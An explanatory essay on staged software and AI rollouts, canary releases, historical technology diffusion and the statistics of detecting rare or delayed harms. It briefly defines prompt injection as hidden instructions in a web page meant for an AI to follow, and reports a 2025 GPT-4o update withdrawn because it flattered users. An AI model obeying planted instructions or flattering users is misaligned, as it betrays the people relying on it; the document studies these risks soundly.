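# Staged rollouts of software and AI as a substitute for slow diffusion

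## What is a staged rollout, and what did slow diffusion teach?

In a staged rollout, which some companies call a "phased rollout", a company releases a product or a change to successively larger groups of users, deciding before each expansion whether to continue. Software firms have done this for years, and AI firms now release many of their systems this way too. The practice matters for safety because software can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks. Cars and telephones took decades to spread, and in that time people learned a good deal about what could go wrong with them.

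Google's web browser, Chrome, is an example. Version 153 came out on 8 September 2026, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, and was to reach users "over the coming days/weeks", according to the release notice, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes the usual process in its guide, *Chrome Release Cycle*. Users of a test version get the release first, followed by a small percentage of ordinary users. Google then widens the release until it reaches everybody, generally within one to two weeks unless a serious problem turns up. An older edition of the guide lists the percentages of users at each step, which were 5, 15, 50 and 100 on Windows and Mac, and 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 on Android. On iPhones, the release followed a fixed timetable outside the Chrome team's control, from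 1 percent of users on the first day to everyone on the seventh.

The first 5 percent are a canary release, a brief first stage in which a small part of a live service gets a change and engineers compare it with the rest. (The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.) Users still on the old version form the control group. If browsers in the canary group crash more often, the engineers can stop the rollout or order a rollback, which returns users to the previous version. Each Chromium rollout also contains two builds that are identical except for their number, "to get better statistical data". Presumably, comparing these two builds shows the engineers how much difference chance alone can make.

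Companies often use two other tools alongside staging. A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users without shipping new software. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions on live users, which companies often run to learn which version people prefer rather than whether either is safe.

AI companies tend to choose their first users by invitation or by subscription. A limited preview restricts a new model to invited, vetted or waitlisted users until general availability, when any eligible customer can use it. Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome, a browser extension for its Claude models, as a research preview. It opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan after making Claude more resistant to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping the AI will follow them.

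A slow rollout delays security fixes for the users who are still waiting. Chrome 153, for example, carried 230 of them. An attacker can read a fix in Chromium's public code, work out the flaw and attack people who have not updated. Google may therefore restrict access to the details of a bug until a majority of users have the fix. Version 153 also began a two-week release cycle, down from four weeks, partly because AI tools now find so many flaws, as Mason and Ravichandran explain.

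### How slowly technologies used to spread

Economists call the spread of a technology through a population of users over time its diffusion. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, describe the typical path. People with technical skill or a taste for risk go first, mainstream users follow once the technology has proved its worth, and the cautious come last. Plotted against time, the share of people who have adopted makes an S. Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest, using the logistic formula:

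share of adopters at time t = c / (1 + e^−(k + s × t))

Here c is the ceiling that adoption eventually reaches, s is the speed, and k shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling. The long, flat beginning is the interesting part for safety. A technology takes twelve years to climb from 1 percent of its ceiling to 10 percent at a speed of 0.2 a year, and about fourteen months at a speed of 2.

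Epidemic models, one family of explanations for the S-curve, hold that people adopt a technology as they learn from earlier adopters. If that is right, slow diffusion was itself a kind of staged rollout with nobody in charge, since each buyer could look at the earlier buyers and decide. Other models attribute the curve's shape to differences between firms, such as size or the skill of their workers. The curve describes who has a technology fairly well, but not how much they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies stop following the curve once the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses them.

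The historical delays were long. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues, with 31 technologies and 139 countries, put the average at 41 years, with a steep fall for digital inventions:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before a country adopted it |
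|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These lags cover only the time until a technology arrives in a country, so wide use came later. The lags have not shortened for every technology. The same estimates give 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric vehicles.

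OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within days the chatbot had users in virtually every country, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. The research group Epoch AI reports in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that it reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, as Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all by September 2026.

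The comparison makes ChatGPT's adoption look a little faster than it was, because it counts from a product launch, while the historical lags count from an invention, and language models existed for some years before 2022. Even so, adoption has taken years rather than decades. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Its users were then sending 18 billion messages a week, according to the same paper as quoted in National Review.

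### Learning by using

In a chapter of *Inside the Black Box* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg described "learning by using", which happens after a product leaves the factory and differs from the practice in making it that lowers costs. Some properties of a complicated machine show only after customers have used it for a long time, however carefully the maker tested it. In Rosenberg's main example, aircraft, some of what the airlines learned led to design changes, and some changed only how people flew and maintained the planes.

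Rosenberg was concerned with productivity, but people learn from accidents in the same way. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air because repeated pressurising of the cabin had fatigued the metal. De Havilland had tested the cabin for such fatigue and expected it to last far longer.

The safety learning curve describes the fall in accidents per unit of use as experience with a technology accumulates. Its simplest form is:

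accident rate = a × (cumulative use)^−b

The constant a is the accident rate at the first unit of use, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. If b is 0.3, a tenfold increase in cumulative use halves the accident rate. The number of accidents still grows about fivefold, because use grows faster than the rate falls. So a technology can become much safer per mile or per conversation and still hurt more people every year.

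The formula comes from studies of production costs in industries such as shipbuilding and car making. The engineers Romney Duffey and John Saull extended it to accidents. *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk* (2009) applies it to shipping and rests on one assumption, the "Learning Hypothesis", that people learn from their mistakes as they gain experience. This assumes a lot, because use alone doesn't reduce accidents. Somebody has to notice the accident, trace its cause and change the machine or the way people handle it.

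Experience can also lose its value over time. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not simply fall as it built more planes, because its experience faded and only part of it carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next. Benkard studied costs, so the finding applies to safety only by analogy, but it is still a reason for caution about any product whose maker replaces it every few months.

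### Does learning follow use or the calendar?

In *Learning Curves in Control Rooms*, Duffey and Saull measure progress by accumulated experience. They reject elapsed time, the usual measure, because they think experience fits the accident data better. If they are right, fast diffusion would not reduce learning, and the billionth use of a technology would be equally safe whether it came after fifty years or after a week.

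Some harms do seem to appear sooner with heavier use. Metal fatigue depends on the number of flights, so it appears sooner in a busier fleet. A chatbot fault that occurs once in a billion messages would have come up about 18 times a week at ChatGPT's July 2025 volume.

But having more users does not make an illness appear sooner if it takes twenty years to develop after exposure. Remedies also take time, even when the harm is immediate, because people must investigate, argue, redesign and retrain. If lessons take effect only after a delay of L years, while cumulative use doubles every T years, the present accident rate reflects the experience of L years ago. It is then 2^(b × L/T) times what it would be if people learned at once.

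If b is again 0.3 and the delay is five years, the rate for a technology whose use doubles every ten years is 11 percent higher than under instant learning. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled about every eight months between 2023 and late 2025, and at that pace the rate would be almost five times higher. Nobody has measured b for chatbots, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Learning takes calendar time as well as cumulative use, and a technology that spreads fast accumulates a lot of use in little time.

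### Five things slow diffusion supplied

Much of what people learned about older technologies came from the conditions in which those technologies spread. Slow diffusion gave makers, users and governments five things.

1. Enough use to show rare harms while few people were at risk. Ten thousand people who use a product for twenty years add up to 200,000 user-years, in which a harm that strikes one user in 100,000 each year should appear about twice. A service with 1.2 billion users accumulates the same exposure in an hour and a half. It will meet the harm almost at once, with all 1.2 billion already exposed.

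2. Time for delayed harms to appear. Suppose a harm takes ten years to show, and a technology spreads at the slower of the two speeds above. When the people who made up the first 1 percent fall ill, adoption has reached only about 7 percent of its ceiling. At the faster speed nearly everyone who will ever adopt it has done so years before the first warning.

3. A variety of users and settings. Early adopters are an odd group, and their experience predicts other people's imperfectly. ChatGPT's first users were disproportionately male, Chatterji and colleagues found, and growth later ran higher in poorer countries, while the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. Slow diffusion brought in each new kind of user gradually, so that makers could deal with one group's troubles before the next arrived.

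4. Time for users and institutions to adapt. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops, as Fink and colleagues point out, and they also needed driving lessons, traffic law and insurance. Adaptation of this sort can still be slow where governments insist on it: genetically modified crops take on average about 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO.

5. The passage of lessons between makers. When a product spread over decades, a rival could read about an accident and change its own design before most customers had bought anything. Technical knowledge does travel faster now. WIPO reports that the wait for an invention's first citation in a foreign patent has halved in fifty years. Over a longer period, though, the time a new technology takes to reach the world's countries has gone from about four decades to a few days, and patents are in any case a loose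 proxy for safety lessons, which companies may have reasons to keep to themselves.

Slow diffusion often failed too, because people did not always use the time it gave them to learn. Asbestos and leaded petrol spread over decades and stayed in wide use long after doctors had warned against them.

A staged rollout is a deliberate attempt to create part of that chance in days or weeks, with someone in charge who can stop it. It clearly limits how many people are exposed to a new fault at first. It is much less clear whether it can supply the other conditions on the list, or what could supply them if it can't.

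## How does a canary release decide whether a change is safe?

Engineers run canary releases even after thorough testing, because a test environment never quite matches the real one and some faults appear only with real traffic. Changes are also the most common trigger of outages. In *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, Google examined thousands of its written reviews of failures from 2010 to 2017. It found that new program code triggered 37 percent of the failures, and that changes to configuration, meaning the settings and data a program reads as it runs, triggered another 31 percent.

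### The procedure

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the *Site Reliability Workbook*, is the usual reference. Engineers begin by choosing a canary group, which runs the new version, and a control group, which runs the old one. The canary group has to resemble the whole service in its mix of users and requests. Both groups have to run at the same time, because if engineers replaced the old version everywhere on a Monday and compared the service before and after, they would be comparing a working day with a weekend. The comparison can still mislead, because a freshly started program behaves differently from one that has run for days. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, therefore recommend using a fresh copy of the old version, started together with the canary, as the control.

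A good metric changes sharply when users are having problems and hardly at all otherwise. The share of failed requests and the response time usually qualify, but processor use often doesn't, since it can rise without users noticing. Even error counts can mislead. A web server returns a "not found" error when somebody follows a mistyped link, so one bad link on a popular forum can look like a fault in the new version. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable for each one.

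Engineers decide before the release how bad the results must be to stop it. A loose threshold lets bad changes through, but a strict one stops harmless changes, and people who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects the traffic of many websites, requires each team to define in advance the metrics that indicate success or failure, the stages of the rollout and the response if a stage fails (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025). Deciding this beforehand presumably makes it harder for a team in a hurry to explain away a bad result.

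The engineers then wait for enough data to judge the change. Google's automated system needs at least five minutes of data, while Davidovich and Chamley ask for at least 50 readings of each metric, which can take several hours. Each metric must cover a period no longer than the wait. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the engineers judge it by errors per hour, the count will include errors from before the release.

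Finally, they compare the groups. If the canary has done no worse, they enlarge it and repeat the comparison at the next stage. If it has clearly done worse, they roll it back. If the result is unclear, they can keep the canary at its current size and investigate.

### Worse than what?

Google automated the comparison with its Canary Analysis Service, which in 2018 was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. As Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe in *Canary Analysis Service*, the release tool sets up the canary and requests a verdict from the service. The service then runs a series of checks, each of which uses a statistical test to compare one metric, such as the crash rate, between the two groups. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The verdict is pass or fail, with no probability attached, because every release tool would otherwise need its own rule for acting on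 the probability.

The service judges whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the old version, not whether either version is healthy in absolute terms. If the old version fails one request in ten and the new one does too, the new one passes. A relative test is more practical because good measures of health are surprisingly rare, as Davidovič and Beyer found, whereas a control group gives every team a standard of comparison.

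Comparing each release with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If a check allows the error rate to rise by up to 5 percent, 18 releases in a row that each raise it by 4 percent would all pass, and together they would double it. A canary can also harm the control group, for instance by overloading a database that both use, which may leave little difference between them to detect. Google therefore advises teams to check the whole service against fixed targets as well.

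The service also learns which failed checks are normal for a given program and ignores them. This reduces false alarms, but an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually train the system to accept it. Some engineers have also overruled correct warnings and released broken versions.

### Time, size and metrics

A longer or larger canary gives a clearer answer but exposes more people to any fault. Frequent releases limit how long each canary can run. A team that ships every day can't run a week-long canary unless it runs several at once, which Google strongly advises against because their effects get mixed up. A canary that runs only at night, when traffic is light, will not reveal a fault that appears under heavy load.

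The metric determines how long a canary must run and how many machines it needs. Crashes show up within minutes on a few machines, but a growing backlog of unfinished work may take longer to show or need more machines. Google therefore changes the metrics from stage to stage. The first stage is tiny because nobody yet knows how the release will behave, and engineers judge it by crashes and failed requests. Later stages are large enough for subtler metrics.

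*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, monitors updates over two periods at once. A fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after each update, when most catastrophic faults appear, and a slower one covers 30 days. In one example, the monitoring detected a fault more than 32 hours after the update, with no obvious spike at any point. Such faults typically need a particular customer activity to trigger them. The longer a fault takes to appear, the harder it is to tell which change caused it, and Azure was making more than 300 changes a day.

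### A worked example

For example, suppose a service handles 10 million requests an hour. The old version fails one request in a thousand, but a bug in the new version makes it fail one in fifty. The engineers plan four one-hour stages, at 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent of traffic, and have agreed to roll back if the canary's error rate is more than twice the control group's.

In the first hour, the canary receives 100,000 requests and fails 2,000 of them, where the old version would have failed 100. The error rate across the whole service rises only from 0.1 to 0.119 percent, which somebody watching the overall figure could easily miss. But the engineers compare the canary's 2 percent error rate with the old version's 0.1 percent and roll back the change. The bug has caused 1,900 extra failures, compared with the 190,000 it would have caused in an hour of full release.

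The saving shrinks if the bug stays hidden until a later stage, perhaps because only a heavier load sets it off:

| Stage at which the bug appears | Requests to the new version in that hour | Extra failures | Failures avoided, compared with an hour of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,900 | 188,100 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 19,000 | 171,000 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 190,000 | 0 |

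These figures assume that engineers need an hour to find and undo the bug either way, a simplification Google also makes in its own example. In reality, people notice a fault sooner when it affects everyone. But for a full release to do as little damage as the one-hour canary at 1 percent, engineers would have to find and undo the bug within 36 seconds.

The bug in this example is large and constant. Whether a 1 percent canary could reveal a much rarer bug depends on the sample size.

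### Canaries, feature flags and A/B tests

All three tools give different users different versions, so people often confuse them. Engineers run a canary to find out whether a change has broken anything, whereas they usually run an A/B test to find out which version people prefer. Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process", which is true of the method, but a team running a canary hopes to find no difference between the versions, a result that would usually make an A/B test a wasted effort. A version that wins an A/B test can also be unsafe. OpenAI's A/B tests favoured a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, but the company soon withdrew the update because it flattered users.

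A feature flag controls who has a function at a given moment but doesn't compare anything. It works well with a canary release. A team can ship new code with the function switched off, turn the flag on for 1 percent of users and treat those users as the canary. But a flag is itself configuration, and a mistake with one can do damage. Google Cloud (2025) reported that a configuration change in May 2025 wrongly disabled a flag in its cloud service, and that customers had trouble with their virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

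### How much do canaries help?

Canary releases very likely prevent some outages, given how they work, but how many is much less certain. A commonly quoted figure comes from Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, which estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this figure in a post promoting the release software that Waze uses, and they don't explain how it was estimated.

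Davidovič and Beyer write that the Canary Analysis Service has "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups at Google without it have noticeably more such outages, though those groups may well differ in other ways. The team considered an experiment in which it would ignore some of the failed verdicts, but decided the result would be unclear because luck has so much influence on how bad an outage gets. Instead, it looked at large outages that the service had missed and asked which new feature would have caught them. This is a sensible way to improve the service, but it doesn't measure how many outages the service already prevents.

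The best figures come from Microsoft's Azure, where Li and colleagues report that monitoring caught 155 critical failures early over eight months, in updates to the machines that run customers' software. About one alarm in thirteen was false. No bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage in that period. Most of the authors work for Microsoft. They count failures caught, so the figures don't show how far each failure would have spread or how many a simpler check would have found.

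### When a change skips the stages

Some of the largest outages of recent years happened at companies that already released their software in stages. In each case, the trigger was a configuration or data change that reached every machine almost at once.

CrowdStrike sells a security program that companies install on their computers. It released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it released files describing new kinds of attack without stages. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty one at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

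The underlying bug had been in the program since February. The new type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files allowed any value in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing one. The July file required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the machine. The last of the six findings in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) is that these files should have had a staged rollout too.

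Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 followed the same pattern. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's report. On 29 May Google added a check to the system that authorises customers' requests, and released the code region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one until two weeks later. That new policy contained blank fields, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the authorisation system crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check within forty, but the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many programs restarting at once overloaded the database. Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the bug before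 the release reached customers.

A canary can reveal only the faults that its users happen to trigger, and in both cases the code had passed through its stages without anyone running the faulty part.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is the oddest of the four because the first change was gradual. Cloudflare (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced it to new database permissions, which engineers were introducing to one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, a query to that database produced a file that helped the network recognise bots, and Cloudflare sent each file to its entire network. When the query ran on an updated part, the file was too large for the software that read it. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.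 The gradual change had made the fault harder to diagnose because nobody was comparing the updated parts of the database with the rest.

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare began enlarging a memory buffer in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches all servers within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*). The company had promised after the November outage to stage such changes, but it had not finished the work.

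These fast routes exist because a slow rollout leaves waiting users open to attack, as with Chrome's security fixes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that staging configuration is also expensive, that nobody sees the benefit when it works, and that it may not be worth the delay for smaller companies. Cloudflare decided that the ability to change everything almost instantly is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. It reported that by spring 2026 it was staging most of its internal configuration changes, with automatic rollback. Some of its services now use free customers as the canary group, updating them before paying customers.

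Configuration changes can also disrupt AI services. On 27 February 2026, a change to the settings of a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for business customers for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) promised mandatory checks during future rollouts.

### What kind of harm a canary can catch

Ordinary staging would probably have contained all four outages, because canaries are best at detecting crashes and error messages, which appear at once and can be counted by any monitoring system. Canaries work much less well when the harm is slow, hard to measure, hard to undo or likely to affect somebody else.

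A canary release can detect a harm only if it appears while the canary is still running. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. Likewise, a one-day canary will miss a fault that takes a month to hurt anybody.

The team running a canary release also has to measure the right thing. A server crash leaves a record, but if a chatbot starts giving bad medical advice, its response time and rate of failed requests don't change.

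A rollback has to undo the damage, or at least stop it. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, it protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of those that had crashed needed repair by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 percent to be back online. With a canary release, far fewer computers would have crashed, but it would not have helped those that did. Some harms, such as a data leak, cannot be reversed at all. Google notes that its calculation of the harm a canary does leaves out such incidents and covers only interruptions of service.

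Lastly, a canary release can reliably detect harm only if the harm falls on the people who received the change. If it also spreads to the control group, the difference between the two groups shrinks. Harm may instead fall on people in neither group. If someone uses a new voice-cloning tool to defraud a stranger, the fraudster would look like a satisfied user in the canary's metrics, which don't include the stranger's loss.

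## How rare or delayed a harm can a small first stage reveal?

A bug that makes one request in fifty fail will show up in almost any canary. Other harms are far rarer or take months to develop. Simple arithmetic shows how much a first stage of a given size and length can reveal about them.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose each of n users has the same small probability p of suffering some harm during the stage, independently of the others. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the harm occurs at least once is therefore:

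P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance of at least one case, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. A stage therefore needs about 30,000 users if the harm affects one user in 10,000, and about three million if it affects one in a million. The table gives the chance of at least one case for stages of three sizes.

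| How often the harm strikes during the stage | 10,000 users | 150,000 users | 12 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 78% | over 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 14% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.5% | 70% |

Statisticians call the reverse of this calculation the rule of three. If none of n people suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that none of their patients had died or had complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can't rule out a true rate of 3 percent.

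The same rule applies to AI models. Before a release, developers often run a fixed set of hostile requests through a model and count the harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on 520 requests, the size of one widely used set, cannot rule out a harm rate of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 requests would pass such a test 95 percent of the time. Kaur does not dismiss these tests, which are quite informative about harms that occur once in a hundred requests. Developers could publish the upper limit on the harm rate instead of reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

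All of this assumes that trials are independent, but often they are not. If the 520 requests are variations on 52 templates, and answers within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, the requests provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Similarly, a million messages from a thousand enthusiasts reveal less than a million messages from a million people.

### Telling a rise from bad luck

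One case is informative only if the harm hardly ever happens without the product. Illness, fraud and mental-health crises happen to some people anyway, so the company has to show that they happen more often among users of the new version. This takes a much larger sample. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

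Here p₁ is the rate in the control group and p₂ is the rate in the canary group. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change, called the power of the test, at 80 percent.

Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases in 10,000 takes about 235,000 users per group. The control group would then have about 24 cases on average and the canary group 47. With smaller groups, chance could too easily double the number of cases. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 takes about 16 million users per group. An enormous control group doesn't help very much. If nearly everyone is still on the old version, the canary group in the first example still needs about 157,000 users.

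Pre-release tests of AI models have the same problem. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 4,670 requests per model to detect that a new model gives harmful answers 0.5 percent of the time instead of the old model's 1 percent. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's paper has 2,100 requests.

Engineers can also mislead themselves by checking too often or tracking too many metrics. The 5 percent chance of a false alarm applies to one look at one metric. If they look ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent. With twelve unrelated metrics, the most Google suggests for a canary, it is 46 percent even if they look only once. They can bring the overall chance back to 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence from each metric, but each group then needs about 410,000 users instead of 235,000.

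### From cases to reports

So far the company has known about every case, but nobody automatically records what happens to a person after a conversation with a chatbot.

Suppose a new version of ChatGPT causes serious harm to one user in a million each week. A first stage covering 1 percent of its 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12 million people and produce about 12 cases a week. If 1 percent of cases are reported, OpenAI should expect 0.12 reports a week and would have about an 11 percent chance of receiving at least one in the first week. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one report, it would have to wait 25 weeks, by which time about 300 people would have been harmed.

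A preview with 150,000 users would produce 0.15 cases a week. At the same reporting rate, the developer would hear of a case about once every thirteen years.

The 1 percent reporting rate is an assumption, but low reporting is normal even where official channels exist. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94 percent of harmful reactions to medicines never reached the reporting systems. Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often in general practice, and no more often in hospitals. If 6 percent of the chatbot cases led to a report, the chance of receiving at least one in the first week would be about one half, though a single report would not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

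News coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with a database built from press stories. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database never had more than four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, partly because minor collisions aren't news. But the two counts were also only weakly correlated (0.12), and incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the press record.

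A rise in coverage is also hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched a news-based monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The share of American adults who had used chatbots for health information roughly doubled over the same period. Wider use probably explains some of the increase, but the count can't show whether chatbots behaved worse or journalists became more interested in such cases.

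### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how close a model came to misbehaving. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that asking the same question many times eventually drew harmful answers from models that had seemed safe. It also describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, using 5 percent of the samples that plain repetition would need.

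In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict a model's behaviour at a scale nobody has tested. For each request in a small test, they estimate the probability that the model will answer harmfully. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more requests. Their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000.

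A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, but it is far better than a clean test result that gives no information about the larger scale. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the tested ones. A limited preview can help by supplying real requests to forecast from, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can't account for changes in what people ask over time. The forecasts cover only what a model writes, so they don't measure what happens to the person who reads it.

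### When the harm takes months to appear

A 13-day stage cannot reveal a harm that takes six months to become noticeable, however many users it has. Suppose the one-in-a-million weekly harm takes that long to show. With a billion users, 1,000 people are harmed each week before anyone can tell. When the first cases come to light after 26 weeks, 26,000 people have been harmed, and a rollback does not help them. With a million users, 26 people would have been harmed.

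A short first stage gives little warning of a delayed harm. If the preview lasts 13 days, its users fall ill only 13 days before everyone else, and when the first of them do, the rest of the world has already been using the product for 24 weeks. By then there may also be no control group, because everybody has the new version. To preserve one, a company can keep a small group on the old version for longer, but those users miss whatever is good about the new one.

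Keeping the product at a million users for six months would limit the damage, but it might not reveal much. Cases would appear at a rate of one a week, and if only 1 percent were reported, the company would probably wait years for the first report. Follow-up matters more than continued use. If three million people used the product for a single week and researchers then tracked them all for six months, there would be a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, and about three people would be harmed. Everyone else would have to wait those six months, and tracking three million people is expensive.

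European regulators approved Picato, a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis, in 2012 after trials in which 1,165 patients used it, none for longer than three days. It turned out to be associated with a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) blame the short exposure for the failure to notice the risk earlier. Recruiting ten times as many patients for three days each would presumably not have helped unless someone had kept examining them afterwards.

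### People and effects missing from the first stage

The arithmetic also holds only if the first users are representative of later ones. A canary group drawn at random from existing users usually is, but customers who pay for early access or join a waiting list are not. ChatGPT's early users, for example, were disproportionately male. If a harm affects only teenagers and the preview admits only adults, the preview will reveal no cases, however many people it includes.

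Tests before release have a similar weakness. Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile test requests with about 9,000 requests real users had made to chatbots, and found that requests within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Without some reason to think test requests are like real ones, finding no harm in the tests puts no upper limit on the harm rate in real use.

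Vetting makes the sample even less typical, because it is meant to keep out anyone likely to misuse the product. A preview for hospitals and established security firms may well show that a model gives wrong answers or deletes files, but it will show very little about what fraudsters would do with it. Developers pay testers to act as attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that outsiders could use to check whether the testers behave like the people they imitate.

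Harm to outsiders, such as the victims of voice-cloning fraud, is also hard to trace to a canary when its users are scattered at random across the world, because their victims are scattered too. Releasing the product in one country first could make such harm easier to see, because the police there could compare their fraud reports with those of neighbouring countries. This works less well for online fraud, which crosses borders easily, than for harm from self-driving cars.

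Some effects don't exist until nearly everyone has the product. A navigation app that sends 1 percent of drivers down a quiet side street saves them time, but if it sends every driver there, it creates a traffic jam. The first job applicants to use AI for cover letters may gain an advantage. Once every applicant does so, employers can learn less from the letters, and honest applicants who write well are worse off than before. A small stage can be misleading in such cases because the first users get a benefit that disappears as others join them.

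### What drug approval shows

Medicine has the best-measured staged system. A company tests a new drug on larger and larger groups of people, a regulator decides whether to allow its sale, and doctors and patients can report problems once it is on the market.

Bouwman and colleagues studied 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and found that a median of only 1,787 people had taken each one before approval. For rare-disease medicines, the median was 333. By the rule of three, a harm that none of 1,787 people suffers could still affect one patient in 600. The median for all medicines was about 1,900 in 2011 but generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, as more of the new drugs were for rare diseases or narrow groups of patients.

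An international guideline from the 1990s recommends testing a drug meant for long-term use on at least 1,000 people, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. It gives no reason for these numbers. A harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3 percent of patients and still not appear in any of the 100 people.

A 1 percent stage of ChatGPT would include nearly 7,000 times as many people as the median European trial programme. But doctors in a drug trial examine the participants, often for months, and ask them about side effects, while an AI company running a staged rollout knows far less about each user. The company is therefore well placed to find rare faults that leave a trace in its records, but would have difficulty detecting slow changes in someone's health.

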